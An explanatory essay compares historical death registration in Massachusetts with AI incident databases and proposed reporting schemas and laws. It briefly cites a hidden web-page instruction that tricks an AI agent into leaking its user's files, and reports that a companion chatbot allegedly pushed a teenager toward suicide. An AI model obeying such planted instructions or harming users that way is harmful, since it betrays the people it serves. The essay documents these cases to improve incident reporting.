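# Death registration with standard causes of death as a model for classifying AI incidents

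## How deaths are registered and how AI incidents are recorded

Vital registration is the continuous, legally required recording of births, marriages and deaths. Courts use the records to settle inheritances, and public health officials use them to learn what people die of, where, and at what age. Massachusetts adopted a modern form of the system in 1842, when its legislature required every town to report its deaths and their causes to the state once a year. Standard terms for those causes followed over the next thirteen years.

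Artificial intelligence (AI) failures have no register like the one for deaths. Some recent laws require companies to report their systems' most serious failures, but most public knowledge of AI failures comes from collections that researchers and volunteers compile from news reports. These collections use several definitions of a failure and several sets of labels. Judging whether AI failures could be registered much as deaths are, under a legal duty and in a shared vocabulary, requires knowing how both kinds of record are made.

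### The path of a death

Suppose a farmer dies of typhoid fever. The law first has to make someone responsible for reporting the death, perhaps a relative, a doctor or an undertaker. That person or a local official fills in a form, which asks for the same particulars in every town, including the cause of death. On a modern certificate, a doctor works back from the immediate cause, perhaps a perforated bowel, to the disease or injury that began the chain of events. Statisticians call this the underlying cause and use it to classify deaths in mortality tables. A coder then replaces the doctor's words with a code from a fixed classification. In the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, typhoid fever is A01.0. A central office adds up the coded deaths from all the towns, and a statistician divides the typhoid total by the census population.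 The result is a death rate, say 30 per 100,000 people a year, which allows a fair comparison between a large town and a small one.

Gutman, in *Birth and Death Registration in Massachusetts*, judges registration systems by much the same steps. A good system registers every birth and death, records the cause of each death along with the age, sex and occupation of the deceased, and sends this information to a central agency, preferably one with medical and statistical staff. Massachusetts fell far short of this at the start of the nineteenth century. The law of 1796 required only the names of the newborn and the dead, no state or county office collected the records, and very few communities registered even half of their births and deaths.

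The 1842 act supplied most of the missing steps. Households already had to report deaths to the town clerk. Clerks now also had to record the age, sex and cause, and send a yearly return to the Secretary of State, who had to tabulate the returns and report to the legislature. The Secretary, John Bolles, sent the clerks blank forms six weeks after the act passed. Population figures came from the federal census. Massachusetts still lacked the doctor's certificate and the code. The act required a cause but did not prescribe its wording. A standard list of diseases, which many people wrongly believe was in the act, appeared only in 1847.

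Doctors in Massachusetts saw early on that death registration needed a census. In 1840 the Massachusetts Medical Society considered having its own members collect the returns, because it thought the town clerks incompetent. A committee of the Society dropped the idea the next year because the practices of the Society's members did not cover the whole state and, as Gutman recounts, nobody would know how many inhabitants the reported deaths came from. The Society petitioned the legislature for a better state system instead.

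The law is most often associated with Lemuel Shattuck (1793–1859), a bookseller with little formal schooling. According to Lawthers's *Lemuel Shattuck, visionary* (2020), he taught in Detroit and in Concord, Massachusetts, before entering the book trade, served on the Boston City Council, and designed printed forms for families to record their genealogy. He was the main founder of the American Statistical Association in 1839. Lawthers credits him with securing the 1842 law, but Gutman shares the credit more widely. In Gutman's account, a legislative committee of five, three of them with medical backgrounds, drafted the original bill after petitions from learned societies, and the Association asked Shattuck to approach the committee's members in person. Shattuck's own cause of death was recorded as "paralysis", whereas a doctor today would have to name the condition that caused the paralysis,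 such as a stroke.

### The path of an AI incident

On 1 March 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The event is now Incident 1543 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of AI harms run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Nobody had a duty to report it to the database. Anyone may submit a document, and the editors also look for cases themselves. Incident 1543 entered the collection at least two months after the event.

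Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out what an editor does with such a case. The editor needs at least one source, and the guide ranks primary public documents highest, among them court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures. Independent journalism comes next, and a first-hand post on social media is acceptable when no other direct evidence exists. The editor then asks five questions:

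- Is there a specific event?
- Can one identify an AI system?
- Did that system help to cause the event, in the sense that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does the evidence support the essentials?

The ambulance case easily meets the criteria if the news reports are right. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody acted on would usually not meet the harm criterion.

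Next, the editor decides whether the event is already in the database. Atherton and McGregor distinguish a report, which is a source document, from an incident, which is the database's own short account of an event. In their guide's example, a robotaxi obstructs an ambulance. If a regulator later opens an inquiry into the obstruction, the regulator's notice is added to the existing incident rather than creating a new one. The number of reports per incident therefore varies widely. On the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page, one incident, about OpenAI's handling of violent chats before a school shooting in British Columbia, has 45 reports, while others have only one.

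For a new incident, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, assigns a date, and names the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. Most titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly" because the editors record public allegations without judging whether they are true, whereas a doctor who signs a death certificate certifies the cause of death.

Labels come last, if they come at all. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three sets, each the responsibility of the group that contributed it:

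- The labels of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describe the harm.
- The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers what the system was for, what technology it used and how it failed.
- The labels of the MIT AI Risk Repository cover the area of risk, whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether anyone intended the outcome, and whether it came before or after deployment.

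To assign a GMF label to the Austin ambulance incident, a labeller would need some idea of what went wrong in the driving software. News reports rarely provide this, so GMF lets the labeller mark a factor as known, likely or possible.

In the AI Incident Database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), McGregor chose to let taxonomies compete and avoid the work of agreeing on one. This left coverage patchy. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reported that, of more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. Language models have since filled some of the gap. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses them to label the database's incidents along five taxonomies, and MIT has run all of the incidents through such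 a pipeline. The labels include a harm severity scale of 13 categories.

### Two public collections

McGregor began the work behind the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, modeling it on aviation's accident records. The database held more than 1,000 reports by 2021 and more than 5,000 by January 2026, according to a post from the AIID that month. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 and at least 1783 by late November, but these are identifiers and give only an approximate count of incidents.

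The original hope was that companies and governments would build and share their own incident collections, but McGregor (2026) concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this has largely not happened. A company's frank account of a harm may be used against it in a later lawsuit, and a government that gathers such accounts has to confront powerful firms. Instead, very few people do the work. The leaderboard on the AI Incident Database's *About* page lists one editor, Daniel Atherton, first with 902 new incidents and anonymous contributors second with 156.

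Because the collection depends so heavily on one person's reading, it reflects that person's interests, as Atherton acknowledges. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, at least 15 of which concern Kosovo. Atherton had worked backwards through the local press after seeing reports of AI-generated media around an election there. The Kosovo cluster reflects that decision to look, whereas a sudden cluster in one district of a death register might mean an epidemic. Atherton warns readers not to take such concentrations as a measure of how often harm occurs.

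The other large collection uses software instead of an editor. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service first processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The software then sorts the individual articles in the same way and, if they disagree with the event's label, uses the majority label. Another model writes the title and summary, fills in details such as the type and severity of harm, and checks the ten most similar existing entries for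 a match.

The software adds articles to an event for four days. Later coverage is likely to become a separate event. An AIID editor would attach the regulator's notice to the ambulance incident, but in the monitor it could well become a second entry.

In mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AIID had numbered. Both collections draw heavily on the press, so much of the gap must come from differences in method. The monitor's daily yield is uncertain because the OECD puts it at around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The OECD accepts that its entries probably cover only a subset of the incidents and hazards worldwide, but uses them to follow public attention. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes.

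### The basic terms

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match. An AI hazard is an event or condition involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so, such as a newly found flaw in a hospital's diagnostic software. The OECD counts four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

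Definitions differ on where an AI hazard ends and an incident begins. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses, as does the AIID's. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event is an incident under the AIID's definition but a hazard under the OECD's wording. The OECD's hazard category is also broad enough to include a television interview in which the head of the AI company Anthropic warned that AI agents might take over the internet.

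The OECD sometimes labels as an incident something the AIID normally would not. In September 2026 its software gave that label to a demonstration by researchers that AI assistants could match voters to their ballots in Georgia's voting system. Atherton and McGregor would normally call a demonstration without real-world exploitation an "issue", roughly the AIID's word for a hazard.

The remaining terms come from medicine and statistics, and their meaning is more settled. Three of the examples below use the same imaginary town.

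| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nomenclature | An agreed list of names, so that one thing always goes by the same word | Every clerk writes "consumption" for a lung disease that some doctors call "phthisis" |
| Classification (taxonomy) | The grouping of named things into classes for counting and comparison | Typhoid fever and cholera both go under infectious diseases |
| Completeness | The share of all events that reaches the register | 100 people die in the town and the clerk records 80, so completeness is 80 percent |
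| Exposure (denominator) | The number of people, uses, miles or systems among which the events could have happened | The town has 5,000 inhabitants |
| Rate | Events divided by exposure over a stated period | 100 deaths in a year among 5,000 people make 20 per 1,000 |

The death rate a register shows equals the true rate multiplied by the register's completeness, so the town appears to lose 16 people per 1,000 when it actually loses 20. If a more diligent clerk records every death the following year, the apparent rate rises by a quarter even though the true rate has not changed.

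Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the AIID's reliance on media reports probably makes its figures too low, and that the figures for past years keep changing. A rise in the count could mean more harm, wider use of AI or more searching by editors. Aviation has good data on both deaths and passenger miles, so McGregor's founding paper can cite an 81-fold fall in air deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

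Whether death registration is a useful model for AI turns on four questions:

1. Does a legal duty to report produce complete reports, or do the people under the duty ignore it?
2. Do standard terms need known causes, given that the reasons for an AI system's failure are often obscure?
3. Can different people count and code incidents alike, when one faulty system may harm thousands of people over several years?
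4. Can counts of incidents become rates, when AI has no equivalent of the census?

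## The case for one reporting duty and one set of terms

The fullest case for an official register of AI failures comes from CSET, the Georgetown centre that supplied one of the AIID's three sets of labels. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) studied how American hospitals, transport operators and cybersecurity teams report accidents. They concluded that AI companies should have a legal duty to report certain harms to an independent body in a standard form. The paper also criticises volunteer databases, one of which Frase helped to oversee as a board member of the Responsible AI Collaborative.

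They argue that records that depend on volunteers and the press miss most harms, and that existing records can't be combined because they use incompatible labels. Combined records, they say, would show which failures keep happening, but only a legal duty to report and a common form will produce them.

### Missing reports

New York State requires its hospitals to report adverse events, such as an operation on the wrong patient. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals across the United States, only encourages them to report. From 1998 to 2003, New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 events, while the Joint Commission received 176 from the state over roughly the same period. Dixon and Frase say voluntary figures are low because hospitals gain little by reporting their own mistakes. The ratio of 63 to 1 probably exaggerates the effect of the duty, because New York's list of events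 was broader than the Joint Commission's, which covered only events that ended in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm.

Car crash figures show a similar jump. Between 2016 and 2021 the US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report such crashes, and from July 2021 to May 2023 it recorded 522. The two figures are not quite comparable, since 42 is the number of investigations the regulator chose to open and 522 is the number of crashes in its records. More cars also had the technology by 2023. Even so, the hospital and car figures are good evidence that a duty to report brings in reports that would otherwise never arrive. They don't show how complete the reporting is, because nobody knows how many crashes or surgical errors still went unreported.

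Most of the public record of AI harm is still voluntary. Atherton wrote in early 2025 that the AIID's editors had only recently worked through most of their backlog, and had since found older incidents they had missed. Editors can search the press for such cases. But suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to thousands of people. Each applicant sees one refusal, no newspaper has a story, and only the bank has the data to notice the pattern. Requiring the bank to report may then be the only realistic way to learn of the harm.

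### Incompatible labels

A reporting duty can still fail if it lacks common terms. The National Quality Forum, an American non-profit, publishes a list of serious hospital events that states can write into their own reporting laws. More than half the states have done so, but in different ways. Some copied the list word for word, some added, dropped or redefined events, and others wrote their own list based on the Forum's. These differences make it hard to combine the hospitals' reports into national figures on medical error. Dixon and Frase write that "inconsistent data creates meaningless data". Massachusetts ran the same risk until its standard list of diseases appeared in 1847.

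AI incident databases differ even in their basic fields. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the AIID with the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), an independent collection that began in 2019. Of the 26 public fields in their own proposed record, they counted seven in the AIID and 18 in AIAAIC. The two databases share only five of these: the incident's number, title and date, and the system's developer and deployer. Only AIAAIC has a field for country, so the fields can't be used to count harms by country across both databases. Neither has a field for severity, cause or software version. The comparison slightly understates what the AIID records, because it leaves out the optional GMF labels, which cover causes of failure.

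The databases also differ in what they include. AIAAIC includes smog from the gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI. Agarwal and Nene object that no AI application produced the smog. They also doubt that a copyright lawsuit over the training of OpenAI's models fits the OECD's definition of an incident. Yet that definition covers breaches of intellectual property law during a system's development, so the lawsuit arguably fits. A shared definition would reduce such disagreements but not end them.

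### What combined records could show

A product defect can look like bad luck until several failures are reported together. An OECD article, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, describes a man from Atlanta who spent ten days in jail after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a handbag thief in Louisiana. The police force involved sees only one mistake. If every force reported its false matches and named the software and its version, a regulator could see whether one product kept failing, and perhaps whether it failed more often on certain faces. According to the article, a common framework should help governments find high-risk systems sooner and learn from incidents in other countries.

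The evidence that pooling reports reduces harm is weaker than the evidence that reporting duties produce reports. One of Dixon and Frase's two main examples is operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. New York analysed its mandatory reports and introduced new protocols in 2001, and the number of these errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers this small, the drop could easily be chance. Their other main example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents and recommends changes to prevent them. The NTSB's record is better evidence for investigation than for pooling, since a single well-understood crash can be enough for a recommendation.

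### Why a duty, and why now

American cybersecurity policy relied on voluntary sharing at first. A 2016 government guide recommended that organisations share information about threats, but many were unsure what they could lawfully share and with whom. In 2022 Congress passed a law directing the national cybersecurity agency to require operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Dixon and Frase see this as a precedent for AI, and argue that precise rules about what to report and when can improve the quality of the data as well as the quantity.

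Dixon and Frase accept that a reporting duty will miss some incidents, because a law must define in advance which incidents it covers and AI systems fail in ways that legislators did not foresee. They therefore want voluntary reports and reports from the public alongside the mandatory ones, which is why they call their scheme a hybrid. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, also discusses mandatory thresholds together with voluntary channels.

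*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) argues that countries should agree on a form before they build their reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be costly and inefficient. The state hospital laws support this argument, since each state with its own list now has years of records in that form and a reason to keep it.

### What each proposal would make uniform

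Agreeing that AI needs a common incident reporting form does not settle what the form should contain. Four detailed proposals differ in how far they standardise the fields of a report, the terms used in those fields and the causes of failure. Only CSET's proposal makes a legal duty to report central.

Dixon and Frase's CSET scheme would require companies to report covered incidents to a government agency or another independent body. A central authority would set the minimum content of a report, and each agency could adapt the form to its own sector. An independent agency similar to the NTSB would investigate significant incidents. Dixon and Frase also suggest that AI systems could carry something like a flight recorder to save a snapshot of the model's technical data when an incident occurs.

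In their follow-up paper, *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) set out a reporting form with nine components: the type of event, the type of harm, the mechanism of harm, severity, technical information, context, the people and organisations involved, the response, and the ethical impact. The form lists seven types of harm, including physical, economic and psychological. Companies would have to attach documents describing the model, the wider system and the training data, which databases built from press reports rarely have. The form covers near misses, such as a driverless car running a stop sign at an empty junction, but not hazards, because mandatory reports of every unsafe condition could overwhelm the system.

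The form is much vaguer about causes. It has only two headings for the mechanism of harm, technical factors and other factors (such as misuse or weak governance). Dixon and Frase suggest that a regulator could offer a menu that included biased training data or model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), but they do not draw up a full list or turn their seven severity factors into a scale. They expect some facts to emerge only under investigation. CSET has since gone further into causes. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) drew on AIID incidents to describe how AI causes harm. Hoffmann found six mechanisms and again urged mandatory reporting, as Mitchell (2025) reported in *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*.

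**The OECD.** The common reporting framework of February 2025 began with 88 possible criteria. Perset and colleagues took them from the AIID, the OECD's own incident monitor, its system for classifying AI and its portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appear in at least three of these four sources and added 19 to fill gaps, which makes 29. Seven are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
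- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- the severity
- the type of harm

The date, the country, and the names of the system and its developer are all optional. The written description will usually mention them, but facts in prose are hard to count. A death register with optional dates and places would be nearly useless for finding an epidemic.

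The framework offers a fixed list of answers for many criteria. Severity has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The criterion closest to cause is the system's relation to the incident, and its options include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, human error, and "overreliance and intentional misuse". These options describe the part the AI system or a person played, but not why the system failed. They are also rather coarse, since a driver who trusts an automated car too much and a fraudster who clones a voice would come under the same one. Submitters can also tick a box if the training data or the model was involved and add a short explanation.

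Perset and colleagues offer the framework as a basis for both mandatory and voluntary schemes and leave the choice to each country, so they do not call for a legal duty. They note that some countries may want extra guidelines for collecting information about causes from organisations with privileged access.

**ETSI**, a European standards body best known for telecommunications, turned the OECD's criteria into a technical specification in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines a "common container", a record that computers can exchange. Eight of its 30 fields are mandatory: the OECD's seven and a version number. Most of the permitted terms also come from the OECD, so the specification, like the OECD's criteria, has no list of causes.

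The copying introduced errors. ETSI's severity list includes "incident" twice and omits "disaster". Its list of AI tasks omits "content generation", so it has no ready-made term for a deepfake scam. The machine-readable version lacks several commas and has placeholders where two web addresses should be, so software could not use it without corrections. These faults are easy to fix, but they suggest that the first edition had little practical testing before publication.

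A deeper difference between ETSI's scheme and a death register is where the records go. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) proposes a network of directories instead of a central office. Each entry gives the name, address and contact details of a resource, such as an incident database, and anyone can copy a directory to another server. The design is modelled on a decentralised system for cataloguing software vulnerabilities. ETSI chose it because independent collectors, governments and companies want different things from incident data, and because AI safety and AI security have different needs, with security covered in a separate third part. The directories would help a researcher to find every participating database, but nobody would have the job of adding up the records, which the Secretary of State had in Massachusetts. The specification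 also doesn't create a duty to report, although ETSI intends it to serve laws that do, notably the European Union's AI Act.

**Agarwal and Nene.** Avinash Agarwal works at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, an Indian government body, and Manisha Nene at a defence institute. Their record has the 26 public fields mentioned earlier and four confidential ones about the submitter. Unlike the other proposals, Agarwal and Nene's includes a short list of causes, which they designed for telecoms, energy and similar infrastructure:

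- AI misconfiguration
- predictive maintenance error
- security vulnerability
- human-related AI errors

The list is easy to use but partly repeats other fields. "Predictive maintenance failure" is also a type of incident, so a coder could enter the same failure as both the incident type and its cause. Other failures could fit under more than one cause. A later paper, *Incorporating AI incident reporting into telecommunications law and policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), describes an AI system that passes an operator's standard tests but gives worse service to users in some areas. One coder might call this a misconfiguration and another a human error, because that heading includes design flaws. The original schema provides only a common format, whereas the later paper discusses putting incident reporting into Indian telecoms law.

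Compared with the registration of a death, the proposals come out as follows.

| Part of death registration | Dixon and Frase | Perset and colleagues | ETSI | Agarwal and Nene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a legal duty to report | Yes | No, each country decides | No | No |
| The same particulars on every form | Nine components, which agencies can adapt | 7 of 29 mandatory | 8 of 30 mandatory | 30 fields |
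| Date and place | Yes | Optional | Optional | Yes |
| A cause from a fixed list | No | No | No | Yes, four causes |
| A qualified person to establish the cause | Investigators, for significant incidents | No | No | No |
| A central office to compile the records | Yes | The OECD's monitor | No, linked directories | Not specified |

The proposals reproduce the top half of a death certificate, which covers the circumstances, much better than the bottom half, where the doctor gives the cause. All four have agreed terms for the type of harm, but a term like "physical harm" is closer to the fact of death than to its cause, because a regulator can learn from it that someone was hurt but not what to fix.

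### First uses of the formats

India has moved furthest towards official use. In a gazette notice of 17 April 2026, the Government of India (2026) adopted a "Schema and Taxonomy of an AI Incident Database in Telecommunications and Critical Digital Infrastructure" as a standard under its telecommunications act. The title closely resembles that of Agarwal and Nene's paper, and the standard carries the initials of Agarwal's centre, so it very probably grew out of their work. The notice does not require anyone to report incidents.

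India may introduce some kind of reporting duty. According to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*, the government wants a central database, and its proposed guidelines would call for the cause, location and severity of each incident, and the AI application involved. But guidelines usually carry less force than a statute, and the companies with the most embarrassing incidents would have the most reason to ignore them.

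In September 2025, India also proposed a similar schema for broadband cable networks to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications (ITU, *Proposal for a new work item*, 2025). India submitted a revised draft in June 2026 for a meeting in July (ITU, 2026).

The OECD's criteria have also spread through ETSI, whose container is largely a copy of them. Perset and colleagues also planned to test the framework in practice by having the OECD open its monitor to outside submissions and use the framework as the form. ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, have begun their own project, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* (2025), which covers the content of reports on incidents that have already occurred.

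If all these efforts succeed, AI will have several common formats. Agarwal and Nene grade severity as critical, high, moderate or low, according to how badly an incident affects a service, while ETSI's levels depend on whether harm has occurred and how serious it is. A telecoms company that used both formats might have to grade a nationwide outage twice, and no formula would convert one grade into the other.

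## The case for narrower duties and several classifications

Some of the people who know AI incidents best think AI is too varied for a single register with a single set of terms. They would start with a narrow class of incidents that companies and governments are willing to record, let each field keep its own categories, and link the databases later. They would accept the nuisance of grading one outage on two scales. Lawmakers may have had other reasons, but nearly every law on AI incidents is also narrow, covering only the gravest events or a single industry.

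### The risk of writing things down

McGregor came to this view after eight years of cataloguing AI failures. Companies could be the best contributors to a shared record, because they have the engineers and know how their systems work, but they also have the most reason not to write about failures, because what they write can be used against them in court. An incident catalogue lists harms, and a plaintiff has to prove harm to win damages. In an American lawsuit, each side can also demand the other's internal documents through discovery. If an engineer wrote a frank memo on why a chatbot encouraged a suicidal teenager, it would help other engineers avoid the mistake, but it would also be among the first documents the family's lawyers requested.

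McGregor says the danger is growing because courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and the parties to roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting for the result. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits.

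Fear of lawsuits may suppress incident reports. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report were protected from legal discovery. Physicians may not act as they said they would, so the real effect may be smaller. Wei and Heim also warn that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. A reporting duty does little to prevent this, because it can make a company disclose what it already knows but can't easily force it to find out more.

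Death registration mostly did not have this problem. Massachusetts needed penalties and fees because people neglected to register deaths, but a household that reported a typhoid death to the town clerk gave nobody grounds to sue it.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, worded to avoid adding to the company's liability. He also sees value in what he calls incident analogues, such as user complaints and bug reports, which companies already collect without describing anything as a harm. These practices could well make products safer, but they would do almost nothing for a public register, because nobody can tell from a requirement like "end the conversation when a user mentions self-harm" how many users were harmed before the company wrote it.

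### Why governments might start with security

McGregor thinks a government register of AI harms would be a large step, even though American agencies already collect reports of plane crashes, bad reactions to drugs and dangerous consumer products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its power to publish data on hazardous products, and companies still contest that power. Software has never had a comparable regulator.

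In security, by contrast, governments have helped for decades to run systems such as CVE, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability its own number. Companies generally accept this because they need the information to defend themselves and because they are often the victims of security incidents. McGregor would therefore have governments begin with AI security incidents, such as the theft of a model, or a hidden instruction on a web page that tricks an AI agent into leaking its user's files. Governments could extend the register to other harms once they had the staff and procedures. Until then, he asks them to label the data clearly as security data so that nobody mistakes it for a count of all AI harm.

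The argument is also technically sound. Wei and Heim describe security as protecting an AI system from outsiders, and safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system. A company can often patch a security hole, but it can't correct a single line of code to fix a model that gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations. Publishing the details of an unpatched hole also helps attackers, whereas publishing the details of a safety failure mostly helps other developers.

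But starting with security incidents also determines whose harm the government records first. The register would leave out the Atlanta man whom police jailed after a false facial recognition match, and a loan applicant whom a bank's software wrongly rejects. McGregor's plan would cover them only if governments later broadened the register, and they would still face the political resistance he describes.

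### One register or many

Wei and Heim reviewed the design of reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices that anyone setting up a reporting system has to make. Death registration is one combination of these choices.

| Choice | Wei and Heim's options | Death registration |
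|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Mostly learning, along with proof of death for the courts |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, companies, employees, outsiders, governments | A household or doctor reports to a local official |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | One type, death |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss, or harm | Harm only |
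| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Published tables |

Learning from AI incidents and holding people accountable for them are conflicting goals, because learning depends on people reporting their mistakes freely, and a system meant for accountability may punish them for doing so. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both goals, and suggest that a government that wants both may need two systems.

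The best-known reporting system meant for learning is American aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and other staff report their own errors. NASA runs it because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railways copied it, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would do better than rail, because AI companies compete fiercely, guard technical details and have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

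A second difficulty is that AI crosses administrative boundaries. A death happens to one person in one town, so it is clear who should register it. But an American company may train a model that an Irish firm builds into recruitment software, which then rejects an applicant in Spain. The applicant knows of the rejection, the Irish firm may be able to see a pattern across applicants, and only the American company can examine the model. Knowledge about pesticide incidents in America is similarly spread among farmworkers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several agencies, so regulation there relies on linked reporting systems, in which local offices pass reports up to the states and the federal government.

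Linked reporting systems can work well. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the aviation regulator's systems capture 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. People also don't have to fill in a separate form for each database. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency. Bird strikes are fairly easy to detect, though, because a pilot usually knows when a bird has hit the aircraft. AI incidents can be harder to detect, since a job applicant may never learn that software made the hiring decision.

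The last argument is that a single official classification would serve at least some users badly. McGregor compares a camera that mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager toward suicide, and a deepfake that fooled a bank's identity check. These incidents have little in common besides AI. An engineer would sort them by technique, while a bank might care only about the third and want it filed under fraud. But death registers serve a similar range of users with one classification, because insurers and epidemiologists can regroup the same codes. The argument for several classifications therefore holds only if the official one is too coarse to regroup.

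### The European Union's two duties

The European Union's AI Act sets out two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, sorts emergency calls or helps control a power grid. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk".

Article 73 applies to the provider, normally the company that developed the system. The provider must report "serious incidents", which OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists: death or serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* depend on the harm. If software sorts a heart attack as a minor complaint and the caller dies, the provider has at most ten days after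 learning of the incident. It has two days if a power grid fails or the same infringement is widespread. For most other serious incidents, such as recruitment software illegally rejecting women, it has up to 15 days. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

A hospital or employer that uses the system will often see the harm before the provider does, possibly weeks before. The European Commission's draft guidance on the article, published in September 2025, gives such users 24 hours to tell the provider, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

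The duty to report under Article 73 depends on a judgement about cause, which households in Massachusetts did not have to make. A provider must report an incident once it has established that the AI system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A provider that sincerely doubts the link has grounds to wait, but not beyond the outer time limit. After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Article 73 has no list of causes to choose from. National authorities pass the reports to the Commission, but the article does not require anyone to publish them.

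Some of the most serious AI failures will never enter this system. If a diagnostic AI that counts as a medical device misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under medical device law. Under Article 73, such manufacturers have to report only violations of fundamental rights. Banks have a similar exception because a separate law already makes them report major computer failures. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that a bank would also report discriminatory loan decisions under the AI Act, but not an ordinary breakdown. These exceptions spare companies from reporting the same incident twice, but anyone counting deaths from AI in Europe would have to combine several registers.

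Even the place of registration varies. Most providers report to the authority of the country where the incident happened. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and changed the route for some systems. A provider will usually report to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, if it builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model or if its system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office then informs the authority of the country where the provider has its seat or legal representative. If a provider is based in Ireland, its report of an incident in Spain could therefore reach the Spanish authority or the Irish one, depending on who made the underlying model. A statistician who wanted national totals would first have to re-sort the reports by place of harm.

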